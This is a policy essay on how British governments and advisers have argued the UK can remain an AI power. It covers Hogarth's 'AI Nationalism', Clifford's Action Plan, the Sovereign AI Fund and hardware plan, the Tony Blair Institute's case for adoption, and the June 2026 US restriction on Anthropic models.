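# How the UK government and its advisers argue Britain can remain an AI power

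## Ian Hogarth's 2018 essay "AI Nationalism"

The United Kingdom has several of the world's best universities for AI research and one of the leading laboratories, Google DeepMind, but none of the largest AI companies. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, 44 of the 50 private AI companies that Forbes picked as most promising in April 2026 had their headquarters in the United States, and one, the video-avatar maker Synthesia, was British. British investors, advisers and ministers have argued about how a country in that position can influence the development of AI. The debate dates back to at least June 2018, when Ian Hogarth, an investor who had earlier founded the concert-listings company Songkick, published an essay called "AI Nationalism".

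In this debate, compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Sovereign AI is a country's ability to develop, run or control the AI it relies on, though writers disagree about how much control the term requires. The House of Lords Library found little agreement on what even the broader term digital sovereignty means, beyond a state's capacity to govern its digital economy on its own terms. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reports the view of Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, that a country need not own every layer of the technology if it has enough leverage to make its own choices. Hersey (2026) wrote in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* that by March 2026 sovereignty had overtaken safety as the government's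 main stated worry about AI.

Theresa May's Conservative government was in office when the essay appeared. Three more Conservative prime ministers followed, ending with Rishi Sunak, before Labour won the 2024 election under Keir Starmer. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* describes the AI Taskforce that Burnham set up under Patrick Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser.

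Hogarth has worked for both Conservative and Labour governments. In June 2023 Sunak's government made him chair of a new Foundation Model Taskforce to study the safety of advanced AI. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* gives the taskforce's starting budget as £100 million and says Hogarth agreed to sell personal holdings in companies building foundation models. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute and then, in February 2025, the AI Security Institute, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025). The institute still listed him as its chair in mid-2026.

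### From machine learning to a race between states

In *AI Nationalism*, Hogarth argued that continued rapid progress in machine learning would create a new kind of geopolitics by unsettling states in three ways. Commercial uses would build enormous businesses and destroy millions of jobs, and in the extreme case the country that invested best would end up the richest. Military uses, from cyberattack to autonomous weapons, might give supremacy to whichever country spent earliest. More general AI would also speed up science. Hogarth imagined a state whose lead in AI let it build the first viable fusion reactor, and he suspected that faster science would be the most destabilising of the three effects.

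In each case what counts is a country's position relative to its rivals, so one government's spending gives the others a reason to spend. Hogarth called the result an arms race, mostly as a figure of speech, and thought it had begun. China had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States was blocking Chinese purchases of technology companies more often. France had decided in January 2018 that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval. He then set out what a state can do to advance its position, roughly in order of how often governments had done each thing over the previous decade:

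1. Fund machine-learning research and universities.
2. Shape standards and regulation to suit domestic needs and companies.
3. Subsidise venture capital.
4. Invest directly in important companies.
5. Become a major customer of domestic companies.
6. Block foreign takeovers of domestic AI companies.
7. Block foreign investment in them.
8. Block their partnerships with foreign companies.
9. Nationalise the most important ones.

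Hogarth expected governments to move down the list over the next few years, and in particular to start asking whether to stop or even reverse the sale of important AI start-ups.

Countries outside America and China could lose jobs to automation and be unable to tax the companies responsible, leaving them no obvious way to support the people who lose out. In 2018 Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu took most of the commercial gains from machine learning. Large multinationals were paying a smaller share of their profits in tax than in 2000, and less still outside their home countries. Hogarth quoted the Beijing venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee, who foresaw such countries becoming economically dependent on whichever power supplied their software, and taking welfare payments in return for letting its companies keep profiting from their users. Hogarth thought this would be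 "a new kind of colonialism". A few days later Matt Clifford, an investor who had commented on the essay before publication, coined the term "AI client states" in *Matt's Thoughts In Between* for countries that would have to align themselves with one of the AI superpowers. He thought a deal for Zimbabwe to send its citizens' facial data to the Chinese company CloudWalk looked like "the thin end of the wedge".

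Nothing like Lee's welfare payments has appeared, but the tax problem has turned out to be real. The House of Lords Library notes that in April 2026 President Trump reportedly threatened a "big tariff" unless Britain stopped taxing the digital services of large technology companies. Government advisers also now share Hogarth's worry about being "just a customer state". In October 2026 the Council for Science and Technology warned that without urgent action Britain risked becoming a high-value AI customer, according to *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026).

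### DeepMind and the British case

Hogarth did not think Britain was doomed to that role. He guessed that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of AI research, and Britain and Canada had far more than their share of them. He also thought smaller states could still afford to compete on compute. But he said that if progress came to depend on large numbers of competent engineers and less on a few exceptional researchers, the advantage would pass to the biggest developed countries.

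Much of the British talent worked at DeepMind in London, which Google had bought in 2014 for £400 million. At the time of the sale, DeepMind had trained a program to play Atari video games but had not yet built AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Parliament took little notice of the sale. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a critical history of industrial policy for AI, finds a mention in a general House of Lords debate on research spending, several months after the deal closed.

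Hogarth believed that Britain would be better off with an independent DeepMind, but he conceded much of the case for selling it to Google. DeepMind had no revenue in 2014, and to follow the same plan alone it would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars over the next four years, which would have been difficult at the time. He also acknowledged that Google had been an excellent owner and that selling was probably the most ambitious path open to the founders. He asked whether the government should have blocked the sale, whether it could still buy the company back, and whether that would cost $5 billion or $50 billion, but he did not answer these questions.

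A ministerial veto in 2014 would have kept DeepMind nominally British, but the company would still have needed half a billion dollars that, on Hogarth's account, investors were unlikely to provide. Blocking a sale therefore works only if someone in Britain is ready to fund the company instead. Britain was planning to spend about £500 million on AI over several years, and Hogarth asked what would happen if it spent something closer to the annual defence budget of £45 billion, which is ninety times as much, every year. As a precedent he cited the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, which grew from no staff in 1941 to more than 100,000 within three years. The essay gives no budget for the £45 billion, and the suggestion is best read as a claim about how seriously a government would act if it believed Hogarth's forecast.

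Neither main party seemed likely to nationalise DeepMind. Conservative MPs answered Hogarth by citing British Leyland, the carmaker that the state had rescued in the 1970s without lasting success. Labour under Jeremy Corbyn wanted to nationalise railways and water companies but showed little interest in DeepMind. Clifford's only disagreement with Hogarth, a mild one, was about Labour. People close to its leadership had told him that they were seriously considering radical technology policy, so he thought nationalising DeepMind was a real possibility under Corbyn. Corbyn lost the 2019 election, but the Labour government elected in 2024 commissioned Clifford to write its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which proposed investing in British AI companies.

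### Predicting nationalism and wanting it

Hogarth expected AI nationalism but called it "a dangerous path". He thought a race between states would speed up AI and bring forward artificial general intelligence, meaning systems as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. He favoured a defensive "AI patriotism", drawing on George Orwell's 1945 distinction between patriotism, which is devotion to a place and way of life with no wish to force it on others, and nationalism, which is inseparable from the desire for power. Hogarth argued that AI patriotism would be good for smaller countries in the short term, and that Britain should invest in and protect its AI companies so that it had a credible say when governments settled global questions about AI.

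In the long term, Hogarth wanted AI to become a global public good, like GPS or the protocols that run the internet, managed by a non-profit organisation that he described as a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations. He believed this would become more likely as the middle powers grew stronger. These are countries such as Britain, Canada and South Korea, which have considerable technical ability but far fewer AI resources than America or China.

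That link is the weakest step in the essay, because Hogarth asserts it without explaining how it would work. His own account of the race suggests the opposite, since another well-funded national programme adds a competitor. He might reply that a country with nothing to offer cannot press for cooperation. That is plausible, but it makes the outcome depend on how the middle powers use their strength once they have it. Clifford pointed out that Hogarth's model for international control, the Baruch Plan (the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority), had failed. Hogarth's example of a step in the right direction, OpenAI, also looks weaker now. It was a non-profit laboratory when he wrote the essay, but by late 2024 he was citing the company, by then worth over $150 billion, as evidence that the centre of the AI industry had moved from London to Silicon Valley.

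### What happened to the takeovers

In the essay's most testable passage, Hogarth asked what the government would do if Amazon, Google or Tencent made a multi-billion-dollar offer for one of a handful of British companies that were still independent in 2018, and answered, "At present, nothing." The companies included the chip designer Graphcore, the cybersecurity company Darktrace, the drug-discovery company BenevolentAI and Prowler, which worked on automated decision-making.

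The law has changed since then. In 2020 the American chipmaker Nvidia tried to buy Arm, the Cambridge chip designer. The Oxford Internet Institute lists the only four public-interest grounds on which ministers could intervene in a merger at the time: national security, media plurality, public health emergencies and financial stability. Its commentary described treating the Arm deal as a national security matter as "plausible but suboptimal", because the law did not cover Britain's broader strategic interests. Nvidia abandoned the deal in 2022 after regulators in several countries opposed it.

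By then the National Security and Investment Act 2021 was in force. It requires buyers to notify the government before they acquire more than a quarter of a company that does specified work in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. Ministers can also review other deals for up to five years after completion, and can impose conditions on a purchase, block it or unwind it. In November 2022 they ordered Chinese-owned Nexperia to sell most of its stake in a semiconductor factory in Newport, Wales, and an American company later bought the factory.

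So Hogarth was right that governments would turn to the lower half of his list. But national security is still the Act's only test, and the Act does not cover deals from before November 2020, so it does not apply to the sale of DeepMind. Even if it had existed in 2014, a minister would have had to argue that an American company's purchase of a laboratory known for software that played Atari games threatened national security. Hogarth objected that Britain was losing a future source of wealth and influence, which is not a ground for intervention under the Act.

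None of the four companies was sold to the buyers Hogarth named. Graphcore, which had set out to rival Nvidia, was valued at $2.77 billion in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). In July 2024 it sold itself to the Japanese group SoftBank. *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (Sifted, 2024) cites sources who said the price was less than the nearly $700 million Graphcore had raised from investors. Darktrace floated on the London stock market in 2021, and the American private equity firm Thoma Bravo bought it in 2024 for about $5.3 billion. BenevolentAI listed in Amsterdam in 2022, lost most of its value and left the exchange in 2025. Prowler renamed itself Secondmind and turned to software for car engineers.

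Only Darktrace really fits the fear in the essay, because it was a growing British company and the government let an American buyer take it over. Blocking Graphcore's sale would have protected a company that was running short of money and customers. BenevolentAI's troubles had little to do with foreign bidders. In this small sample, failing to grow was a bigger threat to British AI companies than foreign takeover.

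Hogarth's later writing looks more to founders and investors than to governments. In a November 2024 essay for the *Financial Times*, he wrote that the consequences of losing DeepMind now seemed "even more stark", and he blamed a shortage of investors willing to take very large risks. Former founders and chief executives, he noted, made up more than 60 per cent of partners at the top Silicon Valley funds, compared with 8 per cent in Europe. He wanted Europeans to "stop selling the most precious companies to US acquirers", and argued that Arm had reached a value of $160 billion because Nvidia's bid for it failed. Arm is an awkward example of independence, because SoftBank has controlled it since 2016 and listed it in New York. He asked governments for little more than simpler paperwork for start-ups and smaller university stakes in companies founded by academics, and did not repeat the idea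 of buying DeepMind back. In *Why I invested in Orbital*, a 2026 post about a London materials company, he hopes founders and investors will build "the next trillion dollar British company".

Hogarth has an interest in this argument because he is a partner at Plural, a venture fund that owns stakes in the sort of company he wants others to back. In his posts from 2025 and 2026, he writes more often about Europe than about Britain and extends the argument to other technologies. He calls the missile developer Hypersonica a "critical sovereign capability for Europe", and when he announced new funding for Phasecraft, a quantum-computing company he chairs, he was still drawing lessons from "the cost of an early sale to Google".

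## The government's case for owning part of the AI industry

Hogarth wanted Britain to invest in its AI companies so that it would have a say in how the technology developed. Clifford recommended much the same to Keir Starmer's government in January 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published Clifford's 50 recommendations as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), and Starmer endorsed them the same day.

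The plan has three parts. The first covers data, skilled people, regulation and compute, including a twentyfold expansion of publicly funded supercomputers by 2030. The second is about getting public services and businesses to use AI. The third, on "homegrown AI", contains the case for ownership. Clifford assumed that most advanced economies would soon be doing much of what he proposed in the first two parts, so a country that hoped to be among the biggest winners would have to do more.

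### Why Clifford thought buying AI was not enough

Clifford wrote that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024, and he expected a similar rise by 2029. If progress continued at that rate, he argued, AI would by then be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security. The people and countries that decided how the systems worked, and what values they reflected, would have "huge influence over our lives". A country that only buys AI gets no share of the suppliers' profits and has little say in those decisions. In the foreword to the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Starmer divided the world into countries that would make AI breakthroughs and export them, and countries that would have to import them. Clifford wrote in the Action Plan that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker",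 and ministers have repeated the phrase since.

The argument is weaker on growth than on influence. Clifford cites an estimate that AI could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030, but that figure is for adoption and comes from a consultancy's report on Google's impact in Britain. His chapter on homegrown AI has no equivalent figure. A bank or hospital gains as much from an American model as from an equally good British one. Ownership adds the supplier's profits and taxes, its well-paid jobs, and any businesses that grow up around it.

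Clifford wanted the state to invest because the existing frontier companies were so far ahead. He did not expect private investors to fund a new challenger on their own, "especially in the next 2 to 3 years". The state can also offer things a venture fund can't, such as sites for data centres, public datasets, visas, government contracts and introductions to the security services.

He called the whole plan an "asymmetric bet". If AI progress slows, Britain still gains from using today's models and from its infrastructure and trained people. If progress continues, a stake in advanced AI could determine whether Britain helps to shape science and work or leaves that to others. This reasoning supports the first two parts of the plan better than the third, because data centres and engineers keep some of their value if AI disappoints, while shares in a failed AI company do not.

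Clifford looked to 1960s Asia for a model of how the state should behave. He said creating national champions would take "something more akin to Japan's MITI or Singapore's Economic Development Board". He did not develop the comparison, and the two bodies worked very differently. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) built up domestic rivals to foreign companies. It rationed foreign currency and licences for foreign technology, and in 1960 it made IBM license its patents to Japanese computer makers in return for permission to manufacture in Japan. Singapore's board courted foreign multinationals with sites, tax breaks and trained workers.

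Britain has far less control over imports than MITI had, and it could hardly ration American AI without harming the adoption that Clifford also wanted. Most of what he proposed to offer companies is closer to Singapore's method. MITI also did best when Japanese companies were catching up with existing technology. Its own attempt to lead the world in AI, the Fifth Generation Computer project of 1982 to 1992, had little commercial success.

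### How the Sovereign AI Unit works

Clifford's final recommendation was a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, which would invest in companies, form joint ventures and make deals for the state. In exchange for its help, the unit was to secure "economic upside from, and influence on, governance of frontier AI". The government agreed to create it but did not list direct investment, the first item on Clifford's list, among its tools. DSIT set up the Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 with the venture capitalist James Wise as chair, according to the OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026). Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, launched the unit's £500 million fund on 16 April 2026.

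The fund buys shares in British AI companies, from new start-ups to businesses that are already expanding. The UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* lists investments of £1 million to £10 million on the page, but the site's description for search engines gives a range of £1 million to £20 million. The higher figure may include the awards and contracts of up to £10 million that the fund offers separately. £10 million is the safer figure for shares alone, because the site repeats it when describing the investment terms.

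Companies can also get up to a million free hours on the AI chips in Britain's public supercomputers. That equals about 114 chips running nonstop for a year, which is a lot for a start-up but very little for a company training a frontier model. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, Kendall (2026) promised visa decisions within one working day and up to ten free visas for research staff. The fund will pay the legal fees of a start-up that wants to become a British company.

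The fund has five priority areas: computing hardware and infrastructure, foundation models, health, scientific discovery, and AI safety and assurance. For foundation models, it wants new designs and training methods that do not need the budget of a hyperscaler (a company such as Amazon or Microsoft that runs cloud data centres worldwide). So the unit is not trying to copy OpenAI's approach. Its aim is more modest than Clifford's hope for "national champions at the frontier", but realistic for a fund of this size.

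By the launch, the unit had invested directly in Callosum, an AI infrastructure company, and Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who had been one of DeepMind's leading scientists. The government announced the Ineffable Intelligence investment on 27 April. The unit had also signed five agreements giving it first refusal when other companies next raise money.

Kendall stressed that an independent committee chooses the investments, "free from political interference". Ministers therefore cannot order the fund to rescue a failing company, which should protect it from the fate of British Leyland. But this independence also makes the fund a poor way to influence how companies behave, which was half of what Clifford wanted in exchange for the state's help.

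### What the state bought in Fractile

On 11 November 2026 the fund and the state-owned British Business Bank announced an investment in Fractile, a company in London and Bristol that designs chips to run AI faster and with less energy. The whole funding round was worth more than £500 million and valued Fractile at more than £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The other investors included Lightspeed and Redpoint, two American venture firms, and CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

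If the fund kept to its £10 million ceiling, it supplied at most 2 per cent of the money and owns no more than 0.2 per cent of the company. A £20 million investment would have bought up to 0.4 per cent. The British Business Bank may have invested more, but the two would have had to invest £50 million between them to own 1 per cent.

A stake of that size gives the government a share of any profits but no control. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, welcomed the deal and spoke of skilled jobs, industrial strength and Fractile's plans to expand in Bristol. Neither mentioned a board seat, a veto over a future sale or a guaranteed supply of chips. If a foreign company tried to buy Fractile, ministers could use the National Security and Investment Act, which covers computing hardware whether or not the state owns shares.

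The deal is also some evidence against the claim that the market will not pay for British challengers, because Silicon Valley investors were willing to back this one. Clifford might answer that his point was about companies trying to catch the leading AI laboratories, whereas Fractile makes chips. A public investor is probably most useful earlier, when a company has little to show and private money is harder to find. By the November round, Fractile was raising as much from its investors as the government had put into the entire fund.

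In the Budget two weeks earlier, John Healey, Andy Burnham's chancellor, had added £60 million to the fund, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The extra money brings the total to £560 million and would pay for six more investments at the £10 million ceiling. British technology bosses had asked the government in September for more than £20 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure, as Koopman reported in *'Resilience or reliance'* (2026).

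### From growth to security

The argument was partly about security from the start. Clifford wrote that by 2030 national champions at the frontier might be "a critical pillar of our national and economic security", but Starmer presented the plan mainly as a way to raise living standards and improve public services. Kendall shifted the emphasis towards security on 28 April 2026 in a speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank. The official text, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), describes AI as "the engine of economic power and hard power" and says that five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier.

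Kendall defined AI sovereignty as having fewer excessive dependencies and more resilience in the areas that matter most to the country. She rejected self-sufficiency and said Britain would go on using the best technology available. She wanted Britain to gain leverage by becoming "an indispensable partner" in the global supply of technology. To do this, the government would back more British AI companies and work more closely with other middle powers.

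This argument is better than the one about growth because it explains why owning a small part of the industry might be enough. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so larger countries have to negotiate with the Dutch government. A British company would give ministers similar leverage only if its customers could not easily replace it and ministers had some power over what it sold. Kendall's best example was Arm, whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone. But SoftBank controls Arm, so it is unclear how much leverage Arm gives Britain.

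She also announced an AI hardware plan, which she published on 8 June. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) describes its £1.1 billion as "public and private investment", but the main items alone add up to that total and appear to be public money. The £500 million Sovereign AI Fund is separate.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| A national AI supercomputer, due in 2030 | £750 million, including £400 million for specialised chips |
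| A venture fund for hardware companies, led by Playground Global of Silicon Valley | Up to £150 million, from the British Business Bank |
| Help for companies designing and testing new chips | £120 million |
| Training for chip designers and engineers | £80 million |
| Research on hardware security | £18 million |

The most interesting measure is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy chips that do not yet exist. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* commits £150 million to buying inference chips, which run AI models after training. The chips must meet a government specification and outperform the best current hardware. British companies have to compete for the orders. A start-up can use the prospect of an order to attract investors, and taxpayers should pay only for chips that work. A company like Fractile might well gain more from an order than from a £10 million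 investment, and the government would get chips it could use.

TNW, in *The UK just committed £1.3 billion to AI hardware*, objected that these purchases were the plan's only near-term spending and that commercial technology could overtake the supercomputer before it opened. The first objection is slightly overstated, because the government was also about to raise the number of undergraduate bursaries from 300 to 400. But two-thirds of the money is for the supercomputer, which will not be running until 2030.

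Kendall's revenue estimate also looks optimistic. She calculated that 5 per cent of a trillion-dollar world market for AI chips would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue in the early 2030s, or about £36 billion at the exchange rate in the government's announcement. On the same day as the hardware plan, DSIT published a study forecasting revenue of about £14 billion for the whole British semiconductor industry in 2030, or £17 billion if growth was high.

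Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and his ministers have kept the programme but put more emphasis on security. The month before, Anthropic's newest models had disappeared from the major cloud services after a decision in Washington, which gave ministers a recent example of the risk of relying on foreign technology. The University of Bristol, which hosts one of the public supercomputers, called this "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". In Healey's October package, four programmes for biosecurity, cyber defence and the AI Security Institute came to £415 million, about seven times the increase for the Sovereign AI Fund. Narayan said that Britain could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". Yet the package's new biosecurity laboratory will depend partly on American technology, since OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in credits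 for it to use their models.

### The "AI sovereignty plan" and who now runs the policy

In September 2026 SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* described a £1.1 billion "AI sovereignty plan" with £750 million for a supercomputer and domestic chips. This is the June hardware package under another name, as the sums are the same. SC Media UK's *UK government's AI sovereignty plan impacts IT infrastructure decisions* had already used the label on 19 August, taking it from the trade publication IT Pro. The government lists DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* as a publication of the Starmer government.

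The government's own science advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, asked the AI minister in July for a real sovereignty plan. Daws reported the request on 19 October. A plan for chips covers only a small part of the request, which called on ministers to coordinate their choices about AI, spend more on skills and data, win the public's confidence and secure reliable access to the best models.

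In his first week, Burnham abolished DSIT, which had written the hardware plan, and divided its work among three departments. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, according to its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Science and innovation went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. The fact sheet does not mention the Sovereign AI Unit, but the Cabinet Office published the Fractile announcement jointly with the business department and the British Business Bank. Narayan now attends cabinet and works in both departments, according to Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet*.

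In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) described responsibility for technology as scattered across government and found experts divided about the change. Koopman reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) that seven weeks after the old department was broken up, ministers admitted that parts of it still had not been reassigned.

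### Whether the policy is joined up

Critics were complaining about fragmentation well before Burnham broke up the department. *Navigating AI Sovereignty*, published in November 2025 by the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, and its Bennett School of Public Policy, concluded that the government's approach did "not yet" preserve Britain's ability to make strategic choices about how AI develops and how people use it at home. This was partly because gaps between separate policies create dependencies of their own. For example, a company might use a public grant to design a chip, then find that no public body will buy it and that only foreign investors will fund the next stage.

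For hardware, the 2026 measures largely address this. In her foreword to the hardware plan, Kendall conceded that earlier support had consisted of "individually strong but fragmented activities". The plan links design grants to a testing laboratory, a first public order, and investment and export finance for companies that succeed. The Sovereign AI Unit similarly offers money, computing time and visas together. These are the right links to make, but so far they are mostly plans.

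The testing laboratory belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. Its chair, Clifford, also took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the combination "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from leaking out of ARIA.

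The criticism still applies outside hardware. When Onwurah pressed the government about technology sovereignty in the spring, Narayan (2026) replied that the government had tried to explain its views "in various settings". MPs then called for a single strategy, as did the Council for Science and Technology.

Burnham's reorganisation could help or hurt. The new AI Taskforce is close to the prime minister and is responsible for driving the overall strategy, which DSIT was never well placed to impose on other departments. The business department now has the team that screens foreign takeovers and closer ties to the British Business Bank, so the officials who can block a sale are nearer to those who can fund an alternative. But AI strategy is in a different department from both, and Narayan has to do much of the work of connecting them.

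## The case for adopting AI and managing dependence on allies

Clifford wanted the state to help build British companies at the frontier of AI. In *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025), the Tony Blair Institute backed much of the Action Plan and welcomed the Sovereign AI Unit, but wrote that Britain "cannot and should not" race to train frontier models. The institute, which the former prime minister founded in 2016 to advise governments, wants Britain to focus on using AI across health, education, defence and science, and to rely on other countries for the models.

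### Why the institute prefers adoption

The first reason is cost. By mid-2025 a new frontier model could cost more than $1 billion to train, and the institute thought some might cost $100 billion (about £72 billion) by 2030. That is more than a year and a half of the defence-sized budget that Hogarth imagined in 2018. The institute expected fewer than five countries to have enough money, chips and electricity by then. Britain is short of all three, and its industrial electricity costs four times as much as America's. The institute considered a "shoot-for-the-moon" programme of more than £40 billion over five years, and accepted that nothing smaller would let Britain train large frontier models. It rejected the programme because it doubted that Britain could find the money, land or power.

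It also expected most of the economic gains to come from using AI. It cited estimates that AI could save the British public sector £10 billion a year by the end of this parliament and £34 billion a year by the end of the next. Like the £400 billion in the Action Plan, these gains would come from using AI, regardless of who built it. Tony Blair went further in a foreword to a later paper, warning that a country that shuts out the best foreign systems to protect its sovereignty will end up weaker than the countries that use them.

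The savings are forecasts, and they depend on adoption, which has been slow. The institute noted that many British companies had yet to take up even earlier generations of AI. But slow adoption also supports the institute's case for promoting it, because a British frontier model would not help a company that isn't using the American ones.

Adoption needs a lot of computing power too, and the institute gave four reasons for having much of it in Britain:

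1. Some data, for example on national security, health or nuclear power, is too sensitive to send abroad.
2. Essential services must keep running even if a friendly country runs short of compute and puts its own users first.
3. Britain will have little credibility in talks on governing AI if it has hardly any compute.
4. If AI as capable as people arrives within a few years, Britain will need chips to deploy it safely and for its own benefit.

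The second reason is the most persuasive, but building data centres in Britain does not guarantee British control over them. The institute expected private investors to pay for most of the new data centres, and any owned by an American company would still be subject to American law. A data centre can also run only the models that developers agree to supply.

### "Control, Steer, Depend"

The Tony Blair Institute, in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026), described sovereignty as the ability to make deliberate choices about AI while relying on other countries for much of it. A government can choose a different approach for each layer of the technology. It controls systems that are too important to outsource, through ownership, legal authority or sole command, so that no foreign supplier can withdraw them. It steers other systems it doesn't own through regulation, public contracts, standards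 or partnerships. Otherwise it depends on foreign suppliers. The institute distinguished "maker" dependence, where a country negotiates terms such as joint development, from "taker" dependence, where it adopts a whole product that it cannot alter or audit.

The paper's framework is easy to apply to Britain, though Britain is not one of its six case studies. For chips, Britain depends on American designs and Taiwanese factories. The promise to buy British inference chips is an attempt to steer. Britain comes closest to control with its public supercomputers. They use American chips, but a foreign government could not easily take those back, and British officials decide who uses the machines.

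Britain depends almost entirely on American companies for frontier models. It has a little influence over these models through the AI Security Institute, which tests them before release. Control would mean running a model on British machines without needing anyone's permission. In practice, that requires an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters so that others can download and adapt it.

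Britain has more room to limit its dependence in public services. The NHS can own the software that summarises a patient's notes, keep the records under its own rules and insist on being able to replace the underlying model, even though it cannot train a rival to Claude. The institute favours this kind of hybrid and argues that applications create more economic and public value than models do.

Switching cloud providers is harder. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* (2026) described the British cloud market as a case of "managed dependence". Amazon and Microsoft take 70 to 80 per cent of the revenue, and fewer than 1 per cent of customers switch provider each year. The institute saw no point in backing a national competitor, since the British-owned provider UKCloud had already collapsed. It recommended common technical standards and more careful public procurement, but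 admitted that their effect would be limited.

A government can call almost any dependence "managed", but a reasonable test is whether ministers have negotiated terms with the supplier and have an alternative if the supply stops. Britain had neither for frontier models when its dependence was tested in June 2026.

### Larry Ellison's money

Critics say the institute has a financial interest in this advice. Its biggest donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, who co-founded Oracle, an American company that sells cloud services and data-centre capacity. In September 2025 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the *New Statesman* put Ellison's gifts and pledges since 2021 at more than $300 million. Oracle stands to gain if governments adopt AI quickly, welcome private data centres and give up on national clouds. The institute replies that it keeps its intellectual independence and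 that donors do not set its policies.

The funding is a good reason to check the advice against other people's. The advice on the cost of competing holds up. The international affairs think tank Chatham House also thinks Britain should not try to outbuild America or China, according to *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). The funding is a bigger concern on questions of judgement, such as how much risk to accept from American clouds, but even there the advice only partly matches Oracle's interests. Standards that made switching easier would hurt Amazon and Microsoft most, although Oracle, as a smaller rival, might gain some of their customers.

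### The loss of access in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The controls in effect barred everyone who was not a US citizen from using them, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. Four days later Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, asked whether Britain was ready to be cut off from the latest technology. OpenAI then released its newest model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of American organisations that the Trump administration had approved. Starmer resigned on 22 June, while Anthropic's two models were still unavailable. They returned on 1 July.

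British users therefore lost two models for 19 days and had to wait for a third. The economic damage was probably small, because the restrictions covered only the newest systems and a bank or university could go back to an older one. The loss of predictability was more serious. Chatham House said the limits were apparently "at the sole discretion of the Oval Office". Anyone in Britain who builds a service on an American model now has to plan for an interruption that neither the supplier nor British ministers can prevent.

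The episode did not weaken the institute's case against racing to build frontier models, because Britain could not afford to build one in July any more than in May. It did expose a gap in the case for domestic compute. Britain lacked a substitute model and something to bargain with, and neither more data centres nor a small shareholding in a chip company would have provided them.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026) on 7 July. The inquiry had begun in April 2025 and looked mainly at health, quantum technology and space, but the American ban gave the MPs an example for their conclusions on sovereignty. Chi Onwurah, the chair, told the Commons two days later that the ban had proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

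The committee mainly criticised the government's belief that Britain can have sovereignty through leverage, without owning the whole technology. Onwurah said leverage "may not be sufficient". The MPs also found no coherent strategy. The last Conservative government had sorted critical technologies into those Britain should own, those it should develop with allies and those it could buy. Onwurah called these categories a useful start but said the government applied them at too high a level to guide decisions. The same warning applies to the Tony Blair Institute's three similar postures, "Control, Steer, Depend".

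Starmer had refused to publish a list of technologies that needed British investment, because it would mean "telegraphing our specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors". Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports the committee's reply that secrecy probably hid nothing from Russia or China but left British companies "in the dark". Ministers could show any sensitive details to Parliament's intelligence committee in private. The MPs' argument is stronger, since a company cannot plan to fill a gap that ministers refuse to name. But Kendall had just told the committee that she wanted sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and compute. Including frontier models was surprising, because the government's own fund looks for companies that don't need a hyperscaler's budget.

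### The AI Security Institute loses its early access

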